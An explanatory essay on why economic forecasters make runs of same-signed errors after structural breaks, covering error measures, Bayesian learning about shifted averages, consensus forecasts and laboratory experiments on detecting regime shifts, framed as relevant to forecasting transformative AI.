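# How forecasters fail when a regime changes, and what it means for forecasting transformative AI

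## Regimes, forecasts and how errors are measured

Economic forecasters estimate how an economy has behaved and project that pattern forward. When the behaviour changes, their forecasts tend to miss together and in the same direction. For example, UK consumer price inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The Irish Times' *What we must still learn about the great inflation disaster* (2024) reports that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the episode and concluded that central banks in general had largely failed to anticipate the surge.

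AI forecasters face a harder version of the same problem. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would end the period their data come from. They have to decide how much weight to give those data, because too much leads to forecasts that lag behind events for years and too little leads to predictions of a change that never comes.

### Regimes, breaks and recessions

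A regime is a period in which the process that generates a series keeps roughly the same average, trend and relations between variables. A structural break is the point at which one regime gives way to another. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, define it from the modeller's side, as a permanent change in a model's parameters. In the simplest case only one parameter changes, the average level μ of some series y:

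y_t = μ + ε_t up to date τ, and y_t = μ + δ + ε_t after it

Here ε_t is random noise that averages zero, and δ is the size of the change. Economists call this a location shift, a term that also covers a change in trend growth.

Some breaks change the variance of a series but not its mean. US output growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change known as the Great Moderation. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, cite work that dates the break to 1984 and finds a change in the variance of growth but not in its mean. Forecasters who overlooked that break would have misjudged the size of a typical error, but their forecasts would not have been consistently too high or too low. After a location shift, forecasters who keep using the old μ are wrong by δ on average in every period until they update it. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview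 of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, regard such shifts as the main source of forecast failure, by which they mean performance much worse than forecasters had reason to expect. They add that a location shift seldom looks like a neat step in the data. Economies take time to adjust, so the series usually bends towards its new level, and the early part of the bend can look like noise.

A recession is a different kind of event from a regime change. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy, defines a recession as a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, expansion is the normal state and most recessions are brief. The latest recession in its chronology ran from a peak in February 2020 to a trough in April 2020. Because recessions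 recur, a long-run average of growth already includes them.

Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, models the economy as being in one of two states, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate, and moving between them with fixed probabilities. On the NBER's dates, US output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5 per cent in expansions, and 95 per cent of quarters of expansion were followed by another. That implies an average expansion of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 quarters, or five years. Hamilton calls the two states "regimes", but on the definition above they are two phases of a single regime, since the growth rate in each phase and the odds of moving between them don't change. A forecaster can miss the start of a recession badly and still be about right about growth over the decade. But if growth in expansions fell permanently from 4.5 to, say, 3 per cent,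 even a forecaster who called every recession correctly would predict too much growth if they still assumed 4.5 per cent.

It can be hard to tell at the time which of these is happening. Giacomini and Rossi list the slump of 2007 to 2009 as an example of a sharp change in mean growth, but the recession chronology also includes it as an ordinary recession. The answer depends on whether growth later returned to its old average, which nobody could observe in 2009. It also depends on the model. A deep recession looks like a break to someone who assumes a single constant average, while Hamilton's two-state model treats it as a switch to a state the model already includes.

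### Who forecasts, and what they produce

Much of the evidence on forecast errors comes from standing panels of forecasters. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in the last quarter of 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990, with an average of about 40 respondents a quarter. The European Central Bank started its own survey in January 1999 and has averaged a little under 60. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) explains that both surveys withhold respondents' names but give each one an identifying number, so researchers can follow the same forecaster over time. When the Philadelphia survey's organisers asked its members how they worked, most said they used a mathematical model and made subjective adjustments. A past regime can therefore affect a forecast through both the data behind the model and the experience of the person adjusting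 it.

The mean or median of such a panel is the consensus forecast. Private firms such as Consensus Economics also compile consensus forecasts. Averaging reduces the errors that forecasters make independently, which is why a consensus is hard to beat in normal times. It does not reduce errors they share, and after a location shift most forecasters make the same error.

The Congressional Budget Office gives the US Congress economic and budget projections, which generally assume that current law will not change. Central banks forecast inflation and output in order to set interest rates, and the Bank of England has done so every quarter since 1992. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, originally those that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran. They typically give probabilities for questions with a fixed resolution date.

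A point forecast is a single number, such as inflation of 2.4 per cent next year. The number may be the forecaster's mean, median or most likely value, and respondents to the US survey don't have to say which. A density forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes. In the US and European surveys, respondents fill in a histogram with the percentage chance that inflation will fall in each interval. Density forecasts allow a fairer judgement after a miss, because an outcome far from the point forecast may still lie in a range to which the forecaster gave a reasonable probability.

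A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. Most official forecasts are also conditional in a weaker sense, because they rest on conditioning assumptions, which are inputs the forecaster takes as given. The Bank of England, for example, takes the future paths of its own interest rate and of wholesale energy prices from financial markets. Members of its policy committee may expect something else, so the published projection may not be their best guess. A forecast can therefore miss because an input was wrong or because the forecaster misunderstood how the economy works.

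### Measuring the errors

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

e_t = y_t − ŷ_t

where y_t is the outcome in period t and ŷ_t is the earlier forecast of it. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4 per cent for the last quarter of 2022. The outcome was 10.8 per cent, in the table that Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, provide, and the error was +7.4 points.

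Statistical agencies revise many data series, so a forecast's measured error can depend on which version of the data it is compared with. *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Fildes and Stekler, 1999) reports that one set of forecasts of US output growth between 1971 and 1976 had a mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign) of 1.86 points against the data available in 1976 and 1.55 points against the data available in 1985. Some evaluators prefer the latest figures because they think a forecaster should predict what really happened. Others prefer early figures because they think nobody can be expected to predict an agency's later revisions.

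The invented figures below illustrate the usual measures of forecast error. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent for a generation and then shifts upwards. Each forecast was made at the end of the previous year.

| Year | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | +2.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | +2.0 |

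Accuracy means how small a forecast's errors are. The most common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ e_t²] = √(22/5) ≈ 2.1 points

Squaring makes large errors count for more and removes the sign. Bias brings the sign back. It is the mean error,

ē = (1/n) Σ e_t = 10/5 = +2.0 points

and a forecast is unbiased if this average is zero apart from chance. The two measures are connected, because the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the errors. In the table that is 4.4 = 4.0 + 0.4, so about nine-tenths of the squared error is bias. Now reverse the sign of the errors in years 1, 4 and 5. The RMSE is still 2.1, but the bias has gone. Someone who saw only the RMSE could not tell a forecaster who was missing a location shift from one who was coping with a volatile economy.

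An RMSE also depends on the period over which it is measured. For the Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, it was 0.6 percentage points over 2015–19 and 3.7 over 2022–25. A margin of error based on the earlier figure would have been far too narrow for a 2022 forecast.

If forecast errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row would share a sign one time in sixteen. After a break they are not independent, because one shift can produce all five, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence about the forecaster than to five.

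Efficiency is a stricter requirement than freedom from bias. A forecast is efficient if nobody could have predicted its error from information available when the forecaster made it:

E[e_{t+1} | I_t] = 0

where I_t is everything known at time t and E denotes the expected value. Economists distinguish strong efficiency, which takes in all available information, from weak efficiency, which takes in only the forecaster's own past forecasts and errors. The forecasts in the table fail the weaker standard. Suppose the forecaster had added last year's error to each new forecast from year 2 onwards. The errors would have been +1, +1, +1, −1 and 0, and the RMSE would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.9. The same rule does harm when there has been no shift. With the signs reversed as above, it raises the RMSE from 2.1 to 2.7, because it chases noise. The forecaster in year 2 does not know which of the two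 worlds this is.

Evaluators often test efficiency by comparing errors with revisions. If R_t is the latest change to a forecast, they estimate

e_t = α + βR_t + u_t

where u_t is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. A positive β means that after forecasters raised a forecast the outcome tended to be higher still, so they had revised by too little. For the Bank's inflation forecasts of 2015 to 2025, Abiry and colleagues could not distinguish β from zero at any horizon. That is weak reassurance. They had 31 to 42 observations per horizon, and at five quarters ahead their estimate was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.54, which is compatible with no underreaction and with a great deal of it.

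A run of biased forecasts does not prove that a forecaster was irrational. Fildes and Stekler point out that forecasts may be rationally biased after a change of regime, while forecasters are still learning. The one-point error in year 1 of the table might be noise, and a sensible forecaster would barely change the next forecast because of it. By year 4, after misses of one, two and three points in the same direction, a forecast of 2.8 per cent is harder to defend.

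### Three meanings of "anchor"

Discussions of this subject use the word "anchor" in largely unrelated senses. In psychology, anchoring means that an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1970s that people who had just seen a high number on a wheel of fortune gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who had seen a low one.

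Central bankers call expectations "anchored" when households, firms and investors keep expecting inflation to return to its target, whatever the latest figures are. They consider this a success, and researchers use surveys of professional forecasters to check whether expectations are anchored.

Anchoring on a past regime means giving the averages and relationships of an earlier period more weight than the new data warrant. This is the kind of anchoring that matters for forecasts after a structural break. Unlike the number on the wheel, the past is real evidence, and usually the best available. Anchoring on a past regime can also involve anchors in the central banker's sense, which are stable inflation expectations. A model that assumes these expectations will stay stable because they were stable for twenty years will forecast too little inflation if workers and firms start to set wages and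 prices based on recent inflation.

"Warrant" is the difficult word in the definition. In the table, the forecaster moved from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent over five years while inflation averaged 4.5 per cent. Whether that was anchoring or reasonable caution depends on how noisy inflation had been before, how often it had shifted by that much, and how confident the forecaster could reasonably be in 2 per cent at the start. The forecaster's starting belief and confidence in it are called the prior.

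## Theory: why errors keep the same sign after a break

A statistical model and a person's prior can both keep a forecast close to an old average. Models are the simpler case because the error can be calculated exactly from the equation.

### Models that return to the old average

Suppose that each year inflation, in per cent, closes half the gap between its last value and its long-run average m:

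y_t = m + 0.5(y_{t−1} − m) + ε_t

For decades m has been 2, and a forecaster has estimated both numbers correctly. Then m moves to 4. The forecaster doesn't know this and keeps 2 in the equation. The error one year ahead is the true equation minus the forecaster's:

e_t = [4 + 0.5(y_{t−1} − 4)] − [2 + 0.5(y_{t−1} − 2)] + ε_t = +1 + ε_t

Last year's inflation cancels out, so the error averages +1 every year after the shift, even twenty years later. The same subtraction gives an average error of 2(1 − 0.5^h) for forecasts made after the shift and h years ahead, which is 1.5 points at two years and about 1.9 at four. The table shows inflation moving from 2 per cent to its new average, without the noise.

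| Years after the shift | Inflation | Forecast made one year earlier | Error | Forecast made four years earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.75 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +1.75 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 2.875 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +1.875 |
| Once settled | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 2.125 | +1.875 |

The one-year forecasts rise from 2 to 3 because last year's inflation is an input to the equation, not because the forecaster has learned about the break. Once inflation is above 2, every forecast still has it falling back towards the old average of 2. The four-year errors are larger because the forecast has more time to return to that average.

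Economists call models of this type equilibrium-correcting, and they include many of the regression models that forecasters use. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, conclude that any such model will produce a run of biased forecasts when the equilibrium average shifts. They call unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit" in forecast failure. Their argument depends on showing that a model's other faults do much less damage.

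A model may omit a variable that matters. Suppose inflation also depends on import prices, through a term equal to 0.3 times the gap between import price growth and its usual average. A forecaster who omits this term makes larger errors than necessary, but the term averages zero, so the errors do too, and they are no larger than the model's past record would suggest. The omission causes a run of errors with the same sign only if the average growth of import prices changes. If that average rises by 5 points, the omitted term averages +1.5, and the forecaster faces a location shift caused by the missing variable.

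The slope of the equation may also change. Suppose m stays at 2 but the 0.5 becomes 0.8, so that inflation returns to its average more slowly. The forecaster's error is then 0.3(y_{t−1} − 2) + ε_t. Inflation is above 2 about as often as below it, so the error still averages zero. Once inflation has settled into the new pattern, the RMSE is about 12 per cent higher than before, which a forecaster could easily miss.

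Some changes in slope do cause bias. The original equation can also be written as y_t = 1 + 0.5y_{t−1} + ε_t. If the 0.5 becomes 0.75 and the 1 stays the same, the long-run average rises from 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Bias depends on whether the long-run average changes, whichever parameter changes it.

A good record before the break does not protect a forecaster from these errors. In the example, the forecaster's equation was exactly right until the day m changed, and a worse model with no fixed average would have adapted sooner. The algebra proves that an unmodelled location shift is enough to produce a run of errors with the same sign, but not that every such run comes from one. Bad luck, a wrong conditioning assumption or faulty data about the present can produce similar runs for a while.

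### When a policy change moves the relationship

Breaks have many causes, including new laws, new technology and financial crises. Changes in economic policy are a special case, because a forecaster's own model may have helped to justify the policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people base their decisions partly on what they expect policymakers to do, so relationships that economists estimate under one policy will tend to change when the policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

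Suppose that inflation equals the rate that workers and firms expect, plus half of the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level). For years the gap has averaged zero and everyone has expected 2 per cent, so a forecaster who fits a line to the data finds:

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × gap

The government then decides to hold the gap at 2 permanently. The forecaster's equation gives inflation of 3 per cent every year, which is correct in the first year. But once people see that inflation is no longer returning to 2, they begin to expect last year's rate. Inflation is 4 per cent in the second year and 5 per cent in the third, so the errors are +1 and +2. The 2 in the equation was the inflation people expected under the old policy, and the new policy changed that expectation.

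Here the estimated average moved, so the forecasts failed visibly. Clements and Hendry note that a policy model can also go wrong without visible failure. A change in slope, like the one from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example above, may hardly affect forecast accuracy. But policymakers use slopes to work out what a change in interest rates would do, so a wrong slope gives them the wrong answer. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of an untried policy.

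### Learning that the average has moved

No forecaster would keep 2 in an equation forever, but how fast they should abandon it depends on their prior. Two imaginary forecasters illustrate how much the prior matters. Both think that inflation varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For simplicity, one year's inflation doesn't affect the next year's. Inflation then comes in at exactly 4 per cent every year.

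Ruth assumes that the average is a fixed number. Her best estimate is 2, and she holds it as firmly as if she had seen 40 years of data with that average. After n years at 4 per cent, Bayes' rule (the rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence) gives her this forecast:

(40 × 2 + n × 4) / (40 + n)

After ten years she expects 120/50 = 2.4 per cent, and her next error is +1.6. Her forecast reaches 3 per cent only after 40 years. A forecaster who re-estimated the average each year from all the available data would get the same figures.

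Ruth also becomes more confident. The standard deviation of her belief about the average falls from 1.5/√40 ≈ 0.24 to 1.5/√50 ≈ 0.21, even though the true value is more than seven of these standard deviations from her estimate. She applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but she wrongly assumed that the average could not move. If it were fixed, each extra year of data would make her estimate more precise, whatever the data were.

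Omar gives a 99 per cent chance that the average is still 2 and a 1 per cent chance that it moved to 4 just before the first of these years. With normally distributed noise, a year at 4 per cent is exp(2²/(2 × 1.5²)) ≈ 2.43 times as likely if the average is 4 as if it is 2, so each such year multiplies the odds of a break by 2.43. The odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to about 85 to 99 after five years, a probability of 46 per cent, and about 207 to 99 after six, or 68 per cent.

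| Years at 4% | Ruth's forecast (%) | Omar's probability of a break | Omar's forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1% | 2.02 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 13% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 46% | 2.92 |
| 6 | 2.26 | 68% | 3.35 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 93% | 3.85 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 99% | 3.97 |

Omar recovers much faster, but his errors are also positive every year, and the first six are all larger than a point. An evaluator who saw only those six years would have trouble telling him from Ruth.

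The prior has to give a break a probability above zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. If Omar had started with a probability of zero, multiplying it by 2.43 every year would have left it at zero. With these numbers, each tenfold cut in the starting probability adds about 2.6 years to the time he takes to consider a break more likely than not.

Noise matters even more. If its standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1.5, Omar would need about 21 years of inflation at 4 per cent to reach even odds, compared with a little over five. He also knows how large the break would be and when it would have happened, which a real forecaster would not. A forecaster who has to divide the same 1 per cent among many possible sizes and dates will usually take longer.

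A high starting probability of a break leads to false alarms instead. If Omar had started at 30 per cent, one year of 4 per cent inflation would have taken him past 50. But even with the average still at 2 per cent, inflation reaches 4 per cent or more by chance in about one year out of eleven, so he would often announce breaks that had not happened.

The right starting probability for a break is hard to estimate from a calm period. If the chance of a break is 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in 40 years is about 67 per cent. If it is 3 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none is still about 30 per cent. Forty years without a break are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. Forecasters need other evidence, such as longer histories or data from other countries, and they can reasonably disagree about which of those are comparable.

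### Slow learning in a realistic model

Professional forecasters have to learn about several unknowns at once, while Ruth and Omar each have only one. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) find in *Learning about the Long Run* that this can make learning extremely slow. They simulated forecasters who apply Bayes' rule to real US data, and compared their forecasts with those of professionals.

For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, the simulated forecasters use an unobserved-components model. They see the rate itself, y, but not the two parts that make it up:

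y_t = μ_t + x_t

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + √γ σ η_t

x_t = ρ x_{t−1} + √(1 − γ) σ ω_t

Here μ is the long-run level of the rate, and any change in it is permanent. The other part, x, is a temporary deviation, and a fraction ρ of it remains each following quarter. The shocks η and ω are independent and have a variance of 1. σ sets the overall size of the shocks, and γ is the share of the variance that comes from permanent shocks. Someone who knew these values would forecast μ_t + ρ^h x_t for h quarters ahead.

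Every permanent shock in this model is a small location shift, so the model has no single break. γ determines how much these shifts matter. When the interest rate rises by a point, a forecaster who believes that γ and ρ are low will expect most of the rise to reverse soon, while one who believes they are high will expect most of it to last.

In the working-paper version, Farmer and colleagues start their forecasters in the second quarter of 1951, just after the Federal Reserve ended its wartime commitment to hold down short-term rates. The forecasters' prior for ρ has a mean of 0.76, which implies that half of a temporary deviation disappears in about eight months. Their prior for γ has a mean of 0.09, so they think about nine-tenths of the variance of new shocks to interest rates is temporary.

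That was a reasonable reading of history in 1951. Outside wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard almost continuously since its founding. The yield on UK government consols, a type of perpetual bond, had not risen above 6 per cent since the data began in 1727, even during the Napoleonic Wars. US short-term rates then went through an unprecedented rise and fall, climbing for three decades to well over 10 per cent and falling for most of the next four.

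The simulated forecasters underestimated how long both the rise and the later fall in rates would last. Their estimate of the long-run level was consistently below the one they later made with the full data until the early 1980s, then consistently above it until very late in the sample. The same prior produced errors of one sign for decades and then of the other because the forecasters misjudged how persistent the movements were, not whether rates were too high or too low.

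These forecasts reproduce the main patterns in the professional survey. They overpredict rates, with an average four-quarter error of −0.51 points against −0.70 in the survey, and they are revised by too little. A similar model of output growth reproduces the main patterns in the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts, though less closely. In that model, the simulated forecasters' beliefs about how much of a typical shock is permanent hardly changed between 1976 and 2019, because a permanent loss of output and a slow recovery can look much the same in four decades of data.

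The match with the survey shows that reasonable beliefs could have produced the professionals' errors, but not that forecasters held those beliefs. Farmer and colleagues had no record of what forecasters believed in 1951. They searched for the priors that best reproduced the errors and then argued that these priors were plausible.

Their simulation is more informative about the mechanism because the true parameters are known. They generated 500 artificial interest-rate histories, each as long as the real one from 1951 to 2019, and gave forecasters priors centred on different values.

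| Where the priors were centred | Correlation between successive errors | Response to news |
|---|---|---|
| Too little persistence | Positive, 0.16 to 0.19 | Revisions too small |
| On the truth | About zero | Neither |
| Too much persistence | Negative, −0.26 to −0.34 | Revisions too large |

A positive correlation between successive errors means that an error tends to have the same sign as the one before it. This happens when forecasters start out believing that changes fade faster than they do. Forecasters who start with the opposite belief treat temporary changes as lasting, and their errors tend to switch sign. Bayesian learning therefore predicts a run of errors in the same direction only when the prior is centred on too little persistence.

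When the priors were centred on too little persistence, the forecasters' estimates of ρ and γ were still well below the truth after almost 70 years. This is partly because raising either ρ or γ makes movements last longer, so their short-run effects are similar and the data can't easily separate them. Learning ρ took several decades even when Farmer and colleagues removed the permanent shocks, which left no γ to learn. But they expect forecasters to learn quickly about series that repeat a regular pattern or soon return to their average.

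### Would better priors have given better forecasts?

Farmer and colleagues tested whether their simulated forecasters would have done better with weaker prior beliefs in 1951. They gave them nearly flat priors, which treat almost every value of γ as equally likely and allow a wide range for ρ. The average four-quarter error shrank from −0.51 to −0.35 points, but the RMSE, averaged over horizons, was virtually the same. It was very slightly lower at short horizons and slightly higher at longer ones.

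Both results can hold because the RMSE depends on the variance of the errors as well as the bias. Forecasters with flat priors respond more to each movement in interest rates. This reduces their bias when a movement lasts, but adds errors when it reverses. Here the gain and the loss were about equal.

The comparison supports the claim that rational forecasters can make systematic errors. The simulated forecasters already use their past errors to update their beliefs, so correcting for those errors again would not improve their forecasts. At each date they expect their future errors to average zero, and the pattern is visible only to someone looking back over the whole history.

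It is less clear that professional forecasters deserve the same defence. The simulated forecasts had an RMSE about 3 per cent lower than the survey's, which suggests that the professionals gave up little accuracy. The simulated forecasters also had the advantage of knowing the average interest rate for the whole quarter, while survey respondents had to reply around the middle of it. But the result covers only one interest rate over one period, and RMSE treats errors of equal size as equally bad. A government deciding how much to borrow might prefer forecasts with less bias even if the RMSE is the same, because errors of the same sign add up over the years.

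Real forecasters appear to update their long-run views slowly. In *The Term Structure of Expectations* (2021), Crump, Eusepi and colleagues followed individual firms in the Blue Chip survey, a panel of US forecasters, from 1998 to 2005. When growth turned out one percentage point higher than a firm had forecast a year earlier, the firm typically raised its forecast for seven to eleven years ahead by about an eighth of a point. At that rate, four such surprises in a row would raise the long-run forecast by about half a point.

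That is much faster than Ruth, who moves her estimate by 1/41 of the first surprise. A response of one-eighth would correspond to a prior worth seven years of data. For consumer price inflation, Crump and colleagues found no reliable link between short-run errors and long-run forecasts, probably because forecasters trusted the Federal Reserve to keep inflation low. The sample has only seven pairs of years and no major break, so we can't tell from it how the same firms would have responded to one.

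Forecasters can also learn from sources other than past data. Farmer and colleagues tried a version of their model in which forecasters could abruptly revise their beliefs about γ in 1990, by which time bond traders may have become convinced that the Federal Reserve's policy of keeping inflation low would last. In the version that best fit the evidence, the mean of γ fell from 0.19 to 0.11. This applies the Lucas critique to forecasters, because people who believe in a new policy have a reason to discount data from the old one, although they may be wrong about the new policy.

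### Why a consensus doesn't cancel a shared error

How much a consensus gains from averaging depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. Suppose that N forecasters each make errors with variance s², and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. The variance of the average error is:

(1/N²)[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = r s² + (1 − r) s²/N

The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first doesn't depend on N. Suppose a panel has 40 forecasters, and each one's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the consensus error has a standard deviation of √(1/40) ≈ 0.16. If the correlation between them is 0.5, it is √(0.5 + 0.5/40) ≈ 0.72, about the same as for two independent forecasters, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 0.71.

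A location shift makes this worse, because the shared part of the error no longer averages zero over time. Suppose 40 forecasters with Ruth's prior have seen ten years of inflation at 4 per cent. Each forecasts 2.4 per cent, a shared error of 1.6 points, plus an independent personal judgement with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging their forecasts removes nearly all of the personal error but none of the shared error, so the RMSE falls only from √(1.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.68 points for one forecaster to √(1.6² + 0.5²/40) ≈ 1.60 points for the consensus.

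The spread of these forecasts badly understates their error. The standard error of the panel's mean is 0.5/√40 ≈ 0.08 points, but the mean is wrong by twenty times as much. Agreement between forecasters is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they reached their views independently.

The Treasury bill forecasts that Farmer and colleagues studied fit this picture. At four quarters ahead, the average error was −0.70 points for the consensus and −0.68 for the pooled individual forecasts. Those two figures would be close in any panel, because the average error of a mean forecast is roughly the mean of the individual errors. But the median forecaster's own average error was −0.62, so the bias was typical of the panel and didn't come from a few extreme members.

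This can happen even when forecasters have different priors. Crump and colleagues found that US forecasters disagreed widely about the long run, but those forecasters had the same economic history to learn from, and many probably learned similar models. If their priors vary around a value that is too low, the consensus will be too low as well. Adding a forecaster whose errors have a different source improves a panel more than adding another competent forecaster with the same training.

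### Rational forecasts with predictable errors

The errors so far have come from forecasters not knowing either that the average had moved or how persistent its movements were. In *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) assume that forecasters know the true model, the current regime and the probability of moving to another one. Economists call this full-information rational expectations. Errors can still look predictable afterwards, because a rational forecast is an average over the regimes that might occur, but only one of them does.

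Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent in one regime and 4 per cent in the other, with a 5 per cent chance of switching each year. The economy has just moved to the high regime, and forecasters know it. Their forecast for next year is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.9 per cent. Ten years ahead, the chance of being back in the low regime is about 33 per cent, so their forecast is about 3.35 per cent. As long as the high regime lasts, the one-year forecasts are too low by 0.1 percentage points on average and the ten-year forecasts by 0.65.

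These forecasters are making no mistake. If inflation falls back to the low regime next year, the one-year error will be −1.9, and over many changes of regime the positive and negative errors will average out. But an evaluator whose data end before the next switch will find a bias, and might conclude that the forecasters were too slow to update.

Errors also keep the same sign before a break, but in the opposite direction. In the low regime the one-year forecast is 2.1 and the ten-year forecast is about 2.65, so forecasters who allow for a change that hasn't come yet will seem to overpredict inflation for years. Financial economists call this a peso problem. For much of the early 1970s, traders in forward contracts priced the Mexican peso below its fixed exchange rate with the dollar. They looked persistently wrong until 1976, when Mexico let the currency float and it lost almost half its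 value.

Hajdini and Kurmann also find that if only the constants in the economy's equations shift, as in this example, errors are biased but have no systematic relation to current data. If the economy's responses to shocks shift too, errors can also be related to recent outcomes and forecast revisions. The sign of that relation depends on which regimes occurred. In rolling ten-year windows, their simulated rational forecasters seemed to underreact to news in some periods and overreact in others. Forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters show a similar pattern.

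These effects disappear in a long enough sample, but macroeconomists rarely have one. In Hajdini and Kurmann's simple model, the 100 to 200 quarters of survey data usually available were unlikely to be enough. When they fitted that model to US output growth, each regime had a 98 per cent chance of continuing from one quarter to the next, which implies an average length of 50 quarters. At that length, 200 quarters would contain only about four regimes.

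The paper does not claim that professional forecasters are fully rational. In the simple model of output growth, allowing for regime shifts raised the p-value of one standard test from 0.11 to 0.45, which made that test's evidence against rationality much weaker. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecasters were rational.) But the test based on forecast revisions still rejected rationality decisively. In a larger model with changes in monetary policy, the tests did not clearly reject rationality, but the model's implied forecasts generally differed from those of professionals.

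A run of errors in one direction can therefore come from a forecaster who ignored the possibility of a break, one who is learning about the break as fast as the data allow, or one who knows about the break and thinks the new regime may end. Survey data can't easily distinguish these cases, because nobody knows exactly what the forecasters believed beforehand or how likely a break really was.

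## Laboratory experiments on noticing a change

In an experiment, unlike a survey, the researcher can set the chance of a break and tell people what it is. The researcher can then calculate the correct answer and check whether people react too much or too little. People make both errors in these experiments. They overreact in stable, noisy conditions, which fits poorly with the idea that forecasters rely too much on a calm past.

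### An urn that may switch

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) represented the old regime by an urn with mostly red balls and the new one by an urn with mostly blue balls. A computer started with the red urn and drew ten balls, one at a time. Before each draw, including the first, it had a fixed chance q of switching permanently to the blue urn. After each ball, the subject stated the probability that the switch had happened.

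Subjects know q and the contents of both urns, which stay on the screen throughout. The two mixtures mirror each other, so if the red urn is 60 per cent red, the blue urn is 60 per cent blue. A draw from the blue urn is then 60/40 = 1.5 times as likely to be blue as a draw from the red urn. This signal ratio, d, measures how informative a single ball is. With urns that are 90 per cent one colour, d is 9.

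If the first ball is blue, Bayes' rule gives these odds that the switch has happened:

odds = [q / (1 − q)] × d

With a 1 per cent chance of switching and a signal ratio of 1.5, the odds that a switch has happened after one blue ball are (0.01/0.99) × 1.5 ≈ 0.015, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance and a ratio of 9, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × 9 = 1, a probability of 50 per cent. A second blue ball raises the probability to about 4 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

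Suppose someone answers 20 per cent after the first blue ball in both settings. The answer is 18.5 points too high in the first and 30 points too low in the second. This person overreacts in one setting and underreacts in the other because they respond to the ball and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. They predicted that people would tend to overreact where switches are rare and signals noisy, and to underreact where switches are common and signals precise. The hypothesis does not imply which error is more common overall.

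The idea grew out of an older puzzle about tasks in which nothing changes. In the 1960s Ward Edwards studied conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little given new evidence. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described representativeness, which leads people to draw strong conclusions from small samples. Dale Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that people make both errors because they notice how striking the evidence is and give too little weight to how reliable it is.

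Massey and Wu illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time. Four heads in five tosses are (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 13 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and 32 heads in 60 tosses are (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 times as likely, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. But people find four heads in five tosses more convincing.

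### Three studies of system neglect

In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences. Massey and Wu combined 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent chances of a switch with signal ratios of 1.5, 3 and 9, and paid more for more accurate answers. They compared each change in a subject's answer with the change Bayes' rule required, starting from that subject's previous answer, so that an earlier mistake would not count twice.

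After a blue ball, the median answer rose by about 8 points, when it should have risen by about 16. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. With the most frequent switches and the most precise signals, the median revision was 11.6 points instead of 23.1. With the rarest switches and the noisiest signals, it was 2.2 instead of 5.6. The shortfall in points was larger in the first setting, as system neglect predicts. But subjects also made a larger share of the required revision there (50 per cent against 39), so this comparison is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

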